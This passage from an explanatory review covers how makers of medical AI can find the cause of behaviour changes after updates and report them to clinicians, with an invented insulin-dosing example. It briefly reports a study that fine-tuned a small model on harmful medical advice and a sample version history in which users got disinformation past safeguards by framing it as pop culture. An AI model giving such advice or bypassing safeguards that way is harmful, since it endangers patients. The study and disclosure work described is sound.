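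Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores identify the right data. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences the model had needed. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were related to the target, so a high score is a reason to look at a record but falls well short of proof. The study took 1,730 hours of graphics processor time, including failed runs.

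Other methods follow a record's effect through each step of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that much of these methods' error arises because their formulas assume a basic training procedure called SGD, whereas most modern models use one called AdamW. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.43 to 0.83 at a moderate learning rate (the size of each training step). The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the record is used. For a small image model trained with large steps, the correlation was only 0.09 even after the correction.

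Lee and colleagues also found that scores matched the results of retraining less well over longer stretches of training. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 steps, but only 0.17 to 0.22 for a full training run. The rankings of individual blocks showed almost no agreement between runs with different seeds or settings, although the patterns for whole kinds of material did recur. A maker should therefore be wary of naming a single patient's record as the cause of an update, and has much better grounds for naming a ward, a date range or a type of case.

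To check influence estimates, researchers commonly retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and correlate the predicted results with the real ones. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as a practical substitute for removing thousands of examples one at a time and retraining after each removal. A maker that reports influence estimates should also report this correlation for its own model.

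### When the agent gathers its own data

An online learner adds a complication, because each record changes the policy and the policy then determines which records come next. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid most of this by looking at one round of training at a time. Within a round, the agent learns from a fixed set of recent records. Each record's score is

Σ ∇f · ∇J(record)

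summed over the training steps that used it. J is the objective that training tries to raise, and f is the behaviour to explain, such as the log-probability of a given action in a given state. A positive score means the record pushed the policy towards that action. For a dosing agent, f could be the log-probability of recommending the lower dose for a patient with poor kidney function.

In two simple navigation tasks, the most harmful records were often those for which the agent had badly misjudged how good an action was. When Hu and colleagues filtered out harmful records in a wider set of simulated tasks, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training, and scoring the records added little computing time. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a maker can't use them to determine what the agent would have done without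 a particular record.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a record's effect over several rounds, through later training steps and, optionally, the data the agent goes on to collect. In a simulated Moon landing, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful within their own round but helped later. The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots by removing records and retraining over two rounds. Its scores had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the real effects, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that estimates only the immediate effect. The new correlations are higher but still too weak to support a causal statement to clinicians.

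Researchers can replay training in a simulator and let the altered policy collect new data, but a hospital can't treat last month's patients again. The maker of a clinical online learner can retrain on the stored records without the suspect batch, though the later records will still reflect how that batch changed the policy.

### A definition of a behavioural shift

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that an explanation should cover the old model, the new one and the *intervention* that turned one into the other. They write each version as M_t = I_t(M_{t−1}), where I_t is the intervention, such as fine-tuning or a new prompt. A measure B scores the behaviour of interest. A behavioural shift occurs when

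|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the measure and its use.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot gives medical advice, and B is the share of urgent cases in which it tells the user to get immediate help. B is 85% for the original model and rises to 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts. It then falls to 20% when the maker adds a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. With the threshold ε set at ten percentage points, only the 70-point drop counts as a shift, so the maker knows to investigate the prompt.

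The threshold can miss a series of small losses, so the maker still needs to compare performance with the original version, as FDA recommends. B is also an average, so it can hide changes for individual patients, as the sensitivity figure did in the intensive care example.

### Testing the framework on bad medical advice

The researchers then produced a real shift by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. They gave it 93 urgent cases. The model recommended urgent care in ten of them (10.8%), down from 27 (29.0%) before fine-tuning. A placebo model, fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice, recommended urgent care in 36.6% of cases, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate. The fall therefore came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself.

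The researchers next looked for the mechanism. Feature attribution on the new model alone highlighted the word "headache" in one patient's message. Subtracting the old model's attributions showed that the weight on "mild" had risen the most. The two models' internal activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. The researchers replaced the new model's activations in that layer with the old model's, a technique called *activation patching*, and the new model's urgent-care rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%. The reverse swap lowered the old model's rate to 10.8%. Patching an early layer did not help.

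This is good evidence that the layer is involved, but the recovery was partial. A language model judging the answers' safety scored the patched model slightly above the original (3.73 against 3.57 out of 5), so a log that gave only that score would have made the repair look complete. The layer's location also varied between models. In two of the three larger models, the researchers chose a layer nearer the middle, and for one of those two they rejected their first choice because the patched model wrote some broken text.

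The placebo was most useful in a test that did not require access to the model's internals. The researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each case. This made the original Llama model with 8 billion parameters recommend urgent care more often, but had little effect on the version trained on bad advice. A placebo model trained on creative writing also showed no significant response, and the data could not distinguish it from the model trained on bad advice. A maker comparing only the old and new models could have wrongly logged the bad advice as the cause of the weaker response.

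The correct medical advice placebo tests whether the quality of the advice caused the shift, while the creative writing placebo tests whether the medical subject matter did. A maker has to choose the placebo that matches the cause it wants to state.

### Ten requirements, and how many of them methods meet

Ciaperoni and colleagues set out ten requirements, in four groups, for explaining a shift. The last column lists the methods they credit with serving each requirement in their main experiment.

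| Purpose | Requirement | Methods that served it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both versions in the same way | Feature attribution, layer comparison, concept analysis |
| Comparability | Locate the change in the model | Layer comparison, concept analysis |
| Comparability | Tie the difference to the changed behaviour | Placebo comparison, feature attribution, concept analysis, data attribution |
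| Validity | Get the same result with new wording or seeds | Placebo comparison, feature attribution, layer comparison, patching |
| Validity | Show that this intervention was responsible | Placebo comparison, data attribution |
| Actionability | Test the cause by intervening | Patching |
| Actionability | Find something that can correct the behaviour | Steering, data attribution |
| Monitoring | Find when the change began | None |
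| Monitoring | Link each claim to its data and settings | Concept analysis, data attribution |
| Monitoring | State clearly how strong each claim is | Concept analysis |

Concept analysis, which used a sparse autoencoder, covered five requirements, more than any other method. Data attribution covered four, and steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction while the model writes) covered one. Together, the seven methods in the table covered nine of the ten requirements. To cover the tenth, the researchers would have had to analyse copies of the model saved during fine-tuning, which they did not do.

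Nine is a generous count. For data attribution, they ranked the training examples by influence and found that most of the top ten advised delay in urgent cases. They did not remove those examples and retrain, so the link remains a plausible guess. For steering, they show safer answers but do not report a new urgent-care rate. Among the methods for risk models, Hemmat and Fatemi's subtraction of attributions would meet about three. It uses the same cases for both versions, compares the attributions with the change in score, and checks the effect of noise, but it does not test a cause.

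A maker that rents its model from a supplier can fully meet only about three of these requirements: using matched cases, repeating the tests and stating its claims carefully. It can locate a change only in the inputs, and it can't build a placebo version unless the supplier lets it fine-tune one.

The researchers combine their findings in a *transition report*, a structured record of one update. It identifies both versions and the intervention, then gives the size and location of the shift, the evidence for its cause, and how to correct it. It labels each finding as correlational or causal, and lists the unknown starting point of the change as an open item. The final part matches the evidence to laws such as the EU AI Act and warns that this does not establish compliance. The report would suit an auditor, but it gives rates for the 93 cases without listing which answers changed, which a clinician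 would want to know first.

### The insulin agent's new kidney-ward records

In the invented insulin example, the new version gave a lower dose in 48 of the 60 reference cases with poor kidney function and moderately raised glucose. The maker had added records from a kidney ward before retraining and suspects they caused the change. It trains two more models with the same reward, software and other settings as the new version.

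| Training records | Lower doses that remain, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| All records | 48 |
| Without the new kidney-ward records | 5 |
| Without an equally large random batch | 46 |

Removing the ward's records eliminates 43 of the reductions. Removing the random batch, as a control, eliminates two, so having fewer records explains very little. The maker should repeat both runs with several seeds, since retrained models differ by chance. If the results hold, the maker can state in the log that the kidney-ward records caused most of the reductions. The 14 changed doses outside this group need a separate test.

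Two further training runs would make the claim more precise. In the first, the maker could add only the kidney-ward records to the old training data. If most of the 48 reductions appear, those records are enough to produce them, but if few do, the reductions depend on those records combined with something else that was new. In the second, the maker could remove an equal number of older records of kidney patients from other wards. If the reductions disappear then too, the agent may have needed more examples of kidney disease, whichever ward they came from.

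None of these runs shows what in the records lowered the dose, so someone has to read the records to find out. Patients on the ward may have had dangerously low glucose at the old doses. Or the doctors there may prefer to give less insulin, or may have been following an earlier version of the agent.

The runs also do not show that the lower dose is medically right. The agent would have learned a ward's mistaken habit as readily as good practice, and the deletion test would have given the same results, 5 and 46. The evidence on safety still comes from the nine comparable patients who received the lower dose, because retraining the model adds no patients.

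## Choosing what to report and writing the entry for each reader

The maker of the insulin agent now knows that 62 of 1,000 doses changed, which patients most of the changes affect, and what probably caused the changes. It still has to decide whom to tell and how much a nurse with a patient waiting needs to know.

### Why reporting every update fails

Failing to report a change can harm patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2025 draft, describes a tool that measures nodules on chest scans. After a software update, a hospital compared the old and new versions' results on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and for about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to alter their follow-up.

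Reporting every change can lead staff to miss the important ones. Suppose a hospital uses 30 AI tools and each maker issues one small update a month. Staff would get about one notice a day, nearly always about a change that makes no difference to their patients, and they would soon start dismissing the notices.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe several ways in which users can fail to learn about a change. The information may not exist, it may be somewhere they can't reach in time, or it may reach them in a form they can't use. Reporting every change helps ensure that the information exists, but makes it harder to use. They also reject halting updates, because drift would then go uncorrected. The maker therefore needs a rule for choosing which changes to report.

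### The disclosure rule

Ferrario and Hatherley's rule starts with a *profile*, which lists the qualities that matter and how the maker measures each one. The qualities might include accuracy, stability when the data changes, and how well human oversight works. The maker fixes the profile before release and repeats the measurements after each update.

It then sorts the results into a few levels. In the paper's toy example, the profile contains only accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A system that slips from 0.94 to 0.92 stays on the top level. If it falls below 0.9, it drops a level, and the maker has to consider a correction, a return to the old version or a new assessment. The levels have sharp steps so that small fluctuations don't repeatedly trigger reviews.

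Most updates stay on the same level but may still change the advice. For these, the maker calculates a distance from the system as it was at deployment. The simplest version adds up the absolute differences:

Δ = Σ |mᵢ(now) − mᵢ(at deployment)|

Here mᵢ is the result for measure i. The maker must tell users about the update if Δ is greater than ε, the *materiality threshold*. The maker sets ε low enough to trigger a notice before the system drops a level, and can give losses more weight than gains.

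Suppose the maker of a stroke tool tests it on 1,000 reference patients, 200 of them over 75. The figures are invented.

| Measure | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all patients | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy, patients over 75 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Distance Δ | | | 0.24 |

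If the maker allows 0.05 per measure, ε is 0.15 for the three together. The distance of 0.24 exceeds this, so the maker has to tell users, even though overall accuracy is still at the top level.

### When the profile leaves out the affected patients

If the profile contains only overall accuracy, the distance is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so the rule requires no notice even though 20 more of the 200 older patients get a wrong recommendation. Nothing changed for the younger patients, who make up 80% of the set, so the overall loss in accuracy is only a fifth of the loss among older patients. If the update had also corrected 20 errors among the younger patients, the distance would be zero.

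Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to be justified case by case, so the rule works only as well as the ones chosen. Splitting the results by age, sex and ethnicity would help, but it may not be enough. In the admission model that Siddappa and colleagues studied, untested patients lost their places on the alert list in every age, sex, race and payer group. Because the list caught more admitted patients overall, a profile split only by those groups could easily have shown only gains. The maker should ask clinicians which groups to include, and add any others it finds when comparing versions.

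The entry should also include the share of reference cases whose output changed, because averages can hide these changes. For the insulin agent, this share is 6.2% overall but 80% among patients with poor kidney function and moderately raised glucose. If the maker's limit is 10% in any group, the maker has to disclose the update.

With a longer list of twenty measures, chance changes of 0.01 in each would add up to 0.20, nearly as much as the real change in the table. Setting a separate limit for each measure avoids this, and control models retrained on the old data show how much each measure varies by chance.

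Which updates trigger a notice also depends on the version they are measured against. Measuring from the version first deployed catches small changes that add up, a problem that worried participants in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. But in Ferrario and Hatherley's illustration, the third, fourth and fifth updates all trigger a notice because the system is still far from the original version. Even an update that changed nothing would trigger one at that point. An update that restored the original behaviour would trigger no notice, even if staff had spent months getting used to the altered version. It would be better to measure from the version users last heard about, and to keep the distance from the original in the audit record.

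No profile covers all of a system's behaviour, so some changes are worth recording regardless of their measured effect. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose that providers of general AI services log every change to components such as prompts, retrieval or safety filters, update their documentation when measured behaviour drifts, and re-evaluate the system after a large change in its capabilities. They warn that providers may tune their systems to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests drifts. Regularly changing some of the tests would reduce this risk.

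### The stroke-triage example

Ferrario and Hatherley apply their rule to an imaginary hospital tool that reads brain scans and recommends treating a stroke patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. Doctors have used it for eight months and know when to trust it. A firmware upgrade then changes the hospitals' scanners, and the tool's maker retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold.

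Overall performance improves slightly, and the update stays within the approved limits. But the tool now recommends transfer more often for some older patients with moderate stroke scores, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often than before. The rule would flag the update only if the profile included something like the transfer rate for older patients.

The proposed remedy is a banner in the software with the date and the words "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors get a fuller record. The banner should also state the direction of the change, because a hurried doctor can't tell from "may differ" whether to suspect too many transfers or too few.

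In the second half of the example, nobody has told the staff about the update. Four days after it, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) keeps and monitors a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The maker can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change.

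Ferrario and Hatherley would close this gap with a chain of records. The maker discloses the change, the hospital acknowledges it, and the staff who use the tool receive a notice suited to their work. If the maker decides that an update is below the threshold, it records that decision for later review. Ferrario and Hatherley consider any decision made after an acknowledged notice to be made under conditions of appropriate reliance. That goes too far, since someone can click to acknowledge a notice without understanding it. Their view could also shift blame from the maker to the registrar.

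### Update cards and version histories

Hatherley had earlier proposed *update cards*, short documents that a maker issues with each new version. A card would give the new performance figures and describe changes in who is in the training data and in the system's limits and biases. It would also state whether the system now tends to diagnose a condition more liberally or more cautiously. But Hatherley objects that such a card describes the model in general and doesn't explain why its reasoning changed. A list of the patients for whom the system's advice changed would make the card more useful.

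*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an update policy to the model card, so that users know in advance when the maker will retrain the model and how the maker will look for new errors and notify them. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, recommend a short card that clinicians can open inside the software and a longer document for hospital managers that includes the version history. They present these as conceptual templates, not validated tools.

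*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) includes a sample version history for an invented health assistant. The entry for version 1.3 records that users could get medical disinformation past the safeguards by framing it as pop culture. It also lists the components that changed and the incident report that prompted the fix. The entry for version 1.2 is weaker because a reader can't tell from it whether any answers changed. It records that the maker adjusted model parameters to reduce delays and that this affected no safety components.

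Real examples are scarcer and less complete. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to general AI models. Eight published release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behaved, and two flagged changes relevant to safety.

British providers must also list the software that helps them interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The list includes the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is too vague to settle a case like the registrar's, so a hospital should add the date and time.

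A true statement in a maker's notice can leave out a lot. In *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, Carey describes a tool at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center that scores calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. The maker updated it under a predetermined change control plan and promoted "enhanced diagnostic performance" and "enhanced stent detection". Radiologists ran both versions on the scans of 110 patients. The new version found eight of ten stents and the old one found none, so the claim about stents was accurate.

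But among patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 patients moved from the moderate category to minimal. The radiologists concluded that the new version underestimates calcium, and they have stopped relying on it. Their conclusion rests partly on their preference for the old scores, but the drop is clear. The maker could have written: "This version finds more stents. In patients without stents, calcium scores are on average about a third lower than before, and some patients move to a lower risk category."

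An example patient can also help. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a comparison of two versions of a mammography tool on 117,709 Norwegian examinations and shows a woman with a 4-millimetre cancer whose score rose from 5 to 10. A radiologist would probably remember that image longer than a table of averages, although the entry shouldn't use one striking success to represent the whole update.

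### The finished entry for the insulin agent

The entry below goes beyond the legal minimum and has three layers. Each layer covers the change, the patients, the cause, the evidence, the uncertainty and the action. The dates, clinical cut-offs and a few test results are new to the invented example. eGFR is an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, and a value under 30 is poor.

The first layer appears next to the recommended dose:

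> Changed 12 May: for eGFR under 30 and glucose 10–15 mmol/L, this tool now usually advises less insulin (48 of 60 test cases), due to new kidney-ward training data. Safety unknown: check the dose against the ward protocol. *Details / Report a problem*

The maker could show this notice only for patients who fit the description, but that would still include some whose dose hasn't changed and leave out the 14 exceptions. If the hospital can run the old version in the background, the notice could appear exactly when the old and new doses differ. FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* also includes patients among those who should receive information that affects their risk. On a ward, a clinician would have to pass it on to them.

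The second layer goes to the hospital's safety lead two weeks before the update:

> Version 4.2 of the insulin dosing agent replaces version 4.1 on 12 May. *Change and patients.* The recommended dose changed in 62 of 1,000 reference cases. For patients with eGFR under 30 and glucose of 10–15 mmol/L (the kidney group), it fell in 48 of 60 cases, by a median of 2 units, and stayed the same in 12. The other 14 changes have no common pattern. Three are increases, the largest 4 units (list attached). *Cause.* New training records from a kidney ward account for most of the 48 reductions. Five reductions remained when the maker retrained without those records, and 46 remained when it left out a random batch of the same size instead. Repeats with four other seeds gave similar results. The maker does not know what in the records lowered the dose, and has not tested what caused the other 14 changes.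 *Evidence and uncertainty.* The effect on dangerously low glucose is unknown. Of 300 comparable past patients, nine received the lower dose. None of the nine had dangerously low glucose, but the true rate could be as high as 28%, compared with 5% at the old dose. A lower dose at breakfast may also lead to a larger one at lunch, which the maker has only simulated. *Action.* A pharmacist should review the three increases before 12 May. Until the review on 9 June, prescribers should check every dose for the kidney group against the ward protocol. They should report problems both to the maker's safety desk, which is open day and night, and through the hospital's incident system. The maker can restore version 4.1 within an hour.

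The third layer is the audit record for the regulator. The table gives its contents, with the data and code attached as files.

| Item | What the maker records |
|---|---|
| Versions | Identifiers and runnable copies of 4.2, 4.1 and the originally authorised 1.0; installation time at each hospital |
| Type of change | Retraining on new records, as the change control plan allows; same reward, thresholds and data processing |
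| Behaviour change | Every version's dose for all 1,000 cases; 62 differ from 4.1 and 131 from 1.0 |
| Patients affected | The rule for the kidney group, which covers 48 of the 62 changes and is right for 48 of 60 patients; the 14 exceptions; results by age, sex, ethnicity and ward |
| Cause | Data, seeds and outputs for each retraining test; status "tested" for the 48 reductions and "untested" for the other 14 changes |
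| Evidence | Anonymised records of the 300 past patients; simulator version and settings for later doses |
| Uncertainty | How the maker calculated the 28% limit; controls retrained on the old data changed between four and nine doses |
| Disclosure decision | 6.2% of doses changed overall and 80% in the kidney group; limit 10% in any group; notice required; name of the person who decided |
| Action | Notices sent and acknowledged, problem reports received, and the conditions for restoring 4.1 |

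The layers have to agree. If the pharmacist's review leads the maker to correct the half-page, the maker should correct the notice on the ward the same day and keep the earlier wording in the audit record. Only a test with readers can show whether nurses understand the short notice.

### Common faults

The same update could have produced this entry:

> "Version 4.2 delivers performance improvements. Average dosing accuracy is now 94%. New kidney data make dosing safer for renal patients."

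A nurse who reads "performance improvements" in a change log can't tell which patients' doses changed or whether they went up or down. The calcium tool's maker used much the same language for an update that lowered many patients' scores.

The entry gives the 94% only as an overall average, without results for subgroups. The kidney group makes up only 6% of the reference set, so the average could stay the same or rise even if those patients' doses became less accurate. The entry also leaves out the previous figure, so readers can't tell whether 94% is an improvement.

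The last sentence claims that the kidney data caused the change and that the lower dose is safer. The maker can state the first claim only because it retrained the model without those data. Before that test, it should have written "the maker suspects". The only direct evidence for the second claim comes from nine patients.

The entry also gives no way to report a problem. If three patients on one ward develop dangerously low glucose, the nurse has nobody to tell, and the maker misses a report that could have been an early warning that the lower dose isn't safe.

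### Timing and acknowledgement

The safety lead needs the half-page early enough to act on it. Ardic and Dinc suggest that the hospital run its own tests on local equipment after the maker's tests, then give the new version to a small group of users under closer monitoring before everyone gets it. The hospital should agree in advance what would make it return to the old version. For the insulin agent, the hospital could start on one ward and check glucose more often there.

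Ward staff need the notice when they first use the new version. An email the week before is easy to forget, and anyone returning from a long leave will miss a banner that disappears after a month. The software could show the notice until each user has seen it a few times with a relevant patient. The notice shouldn't block the screen in an emergency.

The two kinds of reader also need different acknowledgements. A named person at the hospital should confirm that they have read the half-page and arranged the checks. If nobody confirms by 12 May, the maker should leave version 4.1 running there, unless the update fixes something more dangerous. For ward staff, the software can record when it displayed the notice and to whom. Requiring a signature for every update would bring back the excess of notices that the disclosure rule is meant to prevent.

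The hospital also needs an entry when other equipment changes the tool's results. In another case from the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, a software upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of examinations an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly half. The AI tool had not changed, so its maker might have had nothing to announce. Staff had to set a new threshold for the upgraded machines.

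### When updates come every day

Hatherley doubts that anyone could maintain update cards for a system that changes every other day. The simplest solution is to separate learning from release. The insulin agent could learn from new records every night but keep giving advice from the same version until the maker tests and releases the next one, perhaps once a month. The maker would then write one entry for each release.

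If the advice has to change daily, software can do most of the recording. Every night it saves the new version, runs the reference cases and measures how much the results differ from those of the version users last heard about. Suppose that each day another 1.5% of the kidney group get a different dose, and none go back to their old dose. With a limit of 10%, the total reaches 10.5% on the seventh day and triggers an entry. A comparison with the previous day's version would find only a 1.5% change each time and never trigger one.

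The audit record must also show which version of the model was used for each patient. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes recording every use of a medical model, including its version, its inputs and the user. For a model that updates continuously, the record can also include the state of the model or its memory at the time. An investigator could then reconstruct the advice a patient received, even if the model changed the next day.

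Finding the cause takes longer than one night. When the distance crosses the threshold, the maker should stop the agent's learning, tell users what changed and write "cause not yet tested" in the entry. The maker can complete the entry after the retraining tests. If the agent crosses the threshold every few days, the maker should slow its learning, because staff can't keep relearning when to trust it.

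## Testing whether readers understand the entry

The software can record when it displayed the insulin notice to a nurse, but not whether the nurse understood it. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) argues for checking whether patients can use an explanation, not just whether somebody provided one. A maker can check whether clinicians can use the entry by giving it to them with some test cases before the update goes live.

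### What to measure

The simplest measure is whether readers can predict what the new version will do. A reader studies the entry, looks at a patient's data, and says whether the new version will advise less insulin than the old one, the same or more. The entry's accuracy limits how well readers can score, and the short notice on the ward is right for only 80% of the kidney patients. If readers get about 80% right, the wording is clear and the remaining errors come from the rule. If they get 50%, the maker should rewrite the notice.

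Readers also need to recognise an update that has made the system worse, so they can ask for the old version back. A test in which every update is an improvement can't measure this, because a person who accepts every update without reading the entries would get a perfect score.

The last measure is reliance, which is whether readers follow the AI's advice when it is correct and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose the new version is correct for 15 of 20 patients. A doctor who follows all its advice agrees with it 100% of the time, while a doctor who follows only the correct advice agrees 75% of the time. Judged by agreement rate alone, the first doctor would look like the better user. The test should report both the share of correct advice that readers follow and the share of wrong advice that they overrule.

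Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect than tests of understanding, but in the experiments below they sometimes stayed level when readers' judgement differed greatly, and sometimes changed when readers' behaviour didn't.

### When nobody describes the change

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced update. They asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using face-recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers randomly assigned each search either a model from 2017 or a better one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as last time.

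Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They tended to report a change whether or not there had been one; 57% reported a change when the model had changed, and 62% did when it hadn't.

The better model also helped them less than one might expect. They picked out 63% of the true matches the new model showed them, compared with 56% for the old model, and made about as many false identifications with each. These percentages leave out matches that a model never displayed, so they understate the new model's contribution.

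In a second study, the researchers told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available, but not how it differed. Many makers' notices contain little more than this. Seven of the ten preferred the new model, and they developed conflicting theories about it. Some thought it was better at matching facial details, while another thought the old one considered more of the face. One user found the old model slower, although both took the same time. If a notice doesn't describe the change, clinicians may make up their own explanations, and two doctors on the same ward may reach opposite conclusions.

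An update can also do harm because people have learned the old version well. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using an online game in which players decide whether objects are defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting a right answer earns the player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16. The player can instead be given the correct answer, for no gain or loss.

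Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted all its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new version made errors only where the old one had, while for others it made errors in new places.

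The payments show why this matters. Suppose blue squares make up 20% of the objects and a player has learned not to trust Marvin on them.

| Marvin's errors | Player's earnings per object with the old habit |
|---|---|
| Before the update: all blue squares (20%) | 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents |
| Compatible update: only some blue squares (15%) | 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents |
| Incompatible update: only other objects (15%) | 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents |

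After the compatible update, players can earn slightly more by learning the new rule but lose nothing if they don't. After the incompatible update, the old habit loses nearly all its value, even though Marvin has improved. The placement of the errors in the table is invented and extreme, but in the experiment, too, players who got the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, until they learned the new pattern.

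Players found out immediately whether each decision was right. A doctor may wait hours to see the effect of an insulin dose, and may never find out whether a different dose would have been better, so relearning would probably take longer on a ward. The experiment compared different kinds of update but not different kinds of notice, so it can't show how much of the loss a good log entry would prevent.

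Makers can also give readers less to relearn. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the new model kept only 40% of the old one's right answers, a compatibility score of 0.40. They then changed the training objective to

L_c = L + λD

where L is the ordinary error, D is the error on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much those cases count. Up to a point, a higher λ made the updates more compatible with little loss of performance.

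### Four ways of showing an update

The experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* comes closest to testing a change log. The researchers recruited 308 people online and kept the 280 who passed an attention check and gave usable feedback. Participants trained an agent that moves around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and each step.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The software then proposed a replacement from a set of policies that the researchers had trained in advance, choosing the one that agreed best with the corrections. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

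- 69 people got only a notice that the agent had changed, and could not refuse the update.
- 62 saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 saw them side by side on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 saw them side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept the update or keep the old agent. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over 18 different boards.

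When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They accepted 58% of the harmful updates despite the warning.

The familiar board misled them because it was where the update was most likely to look good. When the researchers asked which agent was better on that one board, this group did best, with 89.8% correct on beneficial updates compared with 77.7%. A maker that illustrates a log entry with the case that prompted the update may mislead clinicians in the same way, because they would see that the update fixed that case and assume it helps elsewhere.

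The two groups were almost equally satisfied, with average scores of 4.90 for the group shown the largest difference and 4.98 for the group shown the familiar board. People who saw the familiar board agreed more strongly that the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. If the researchers had chosen a display by questionnaire alone, they would have had a slight reason to pick the familiar board over the display that exposed harmful updates.

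People who saw the largest differences also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points compared with 8.11 in the group that got only a notice. Part of that gap arose because the notice-only group couldn't refuse an update, so the gap doesn't measure the value of information alone.

A hospital can't copy this method exactly, because the researchers knew how many points each agent would score on each board, and the maker of the insulin agent has no such scores for its doses. The board with the largest difference can also mislead if an update brings one big gain and many small losses, so a log should pair the most striking cases with counts of how many patients gained and lost, as far as anyone can tell. The participants also weren't clinicians, and judging an agent on a grid of coloured balls is much easier than judging one on a ward.

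### Describing only the differences

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found no advantage in describing only what has changed, although the previous result might suggest that an entry should do this. Participants had to predict an agent's next move in a maze, using a decision tree that described its policy. They first memorised the policy of another player, Alice: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something is in the way.

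Each participant used two kinds of tree. A complete tree showed the agent's move in every position. A differences-only tree showed the move only where it differed from Alice's, and read "same as Alice" everywhere else. Both kinds came in a small size, with four or five end points, and a large size, with nine or ten. The researchers excluded 36 of 87 recruits who failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who are fairly comfortable with such diagrams.

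| Complete tree | Differences-only tree | Faster answers with | Correct with complete tree | Correct with differences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | Complete tree (p = 0.004) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete tree (p < 0.001) | 90% | 80% |

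None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. People never answered significantly faster with the differences-only tree, even when it was about half the size. Halfway through, 98% correctly answered a question about Alice's policy, so forgetting it doesn't explain the result. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind takes effort. They also expect the differences-only tree to compare better when policies are too large to show in full, which would include most medical ones.

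The two experiments' findings are consistent because the tasks differ. A person predicting what the new agent will do needs only the new policy, so describing it as "same as Alice" adds a step. Deciding whether an update helped requires comparing two policies, and a display that highlights the contrast makes that easier. The successful display in the grid experiment used the difference between the agents to select the board, then showed everything both agents did on it.

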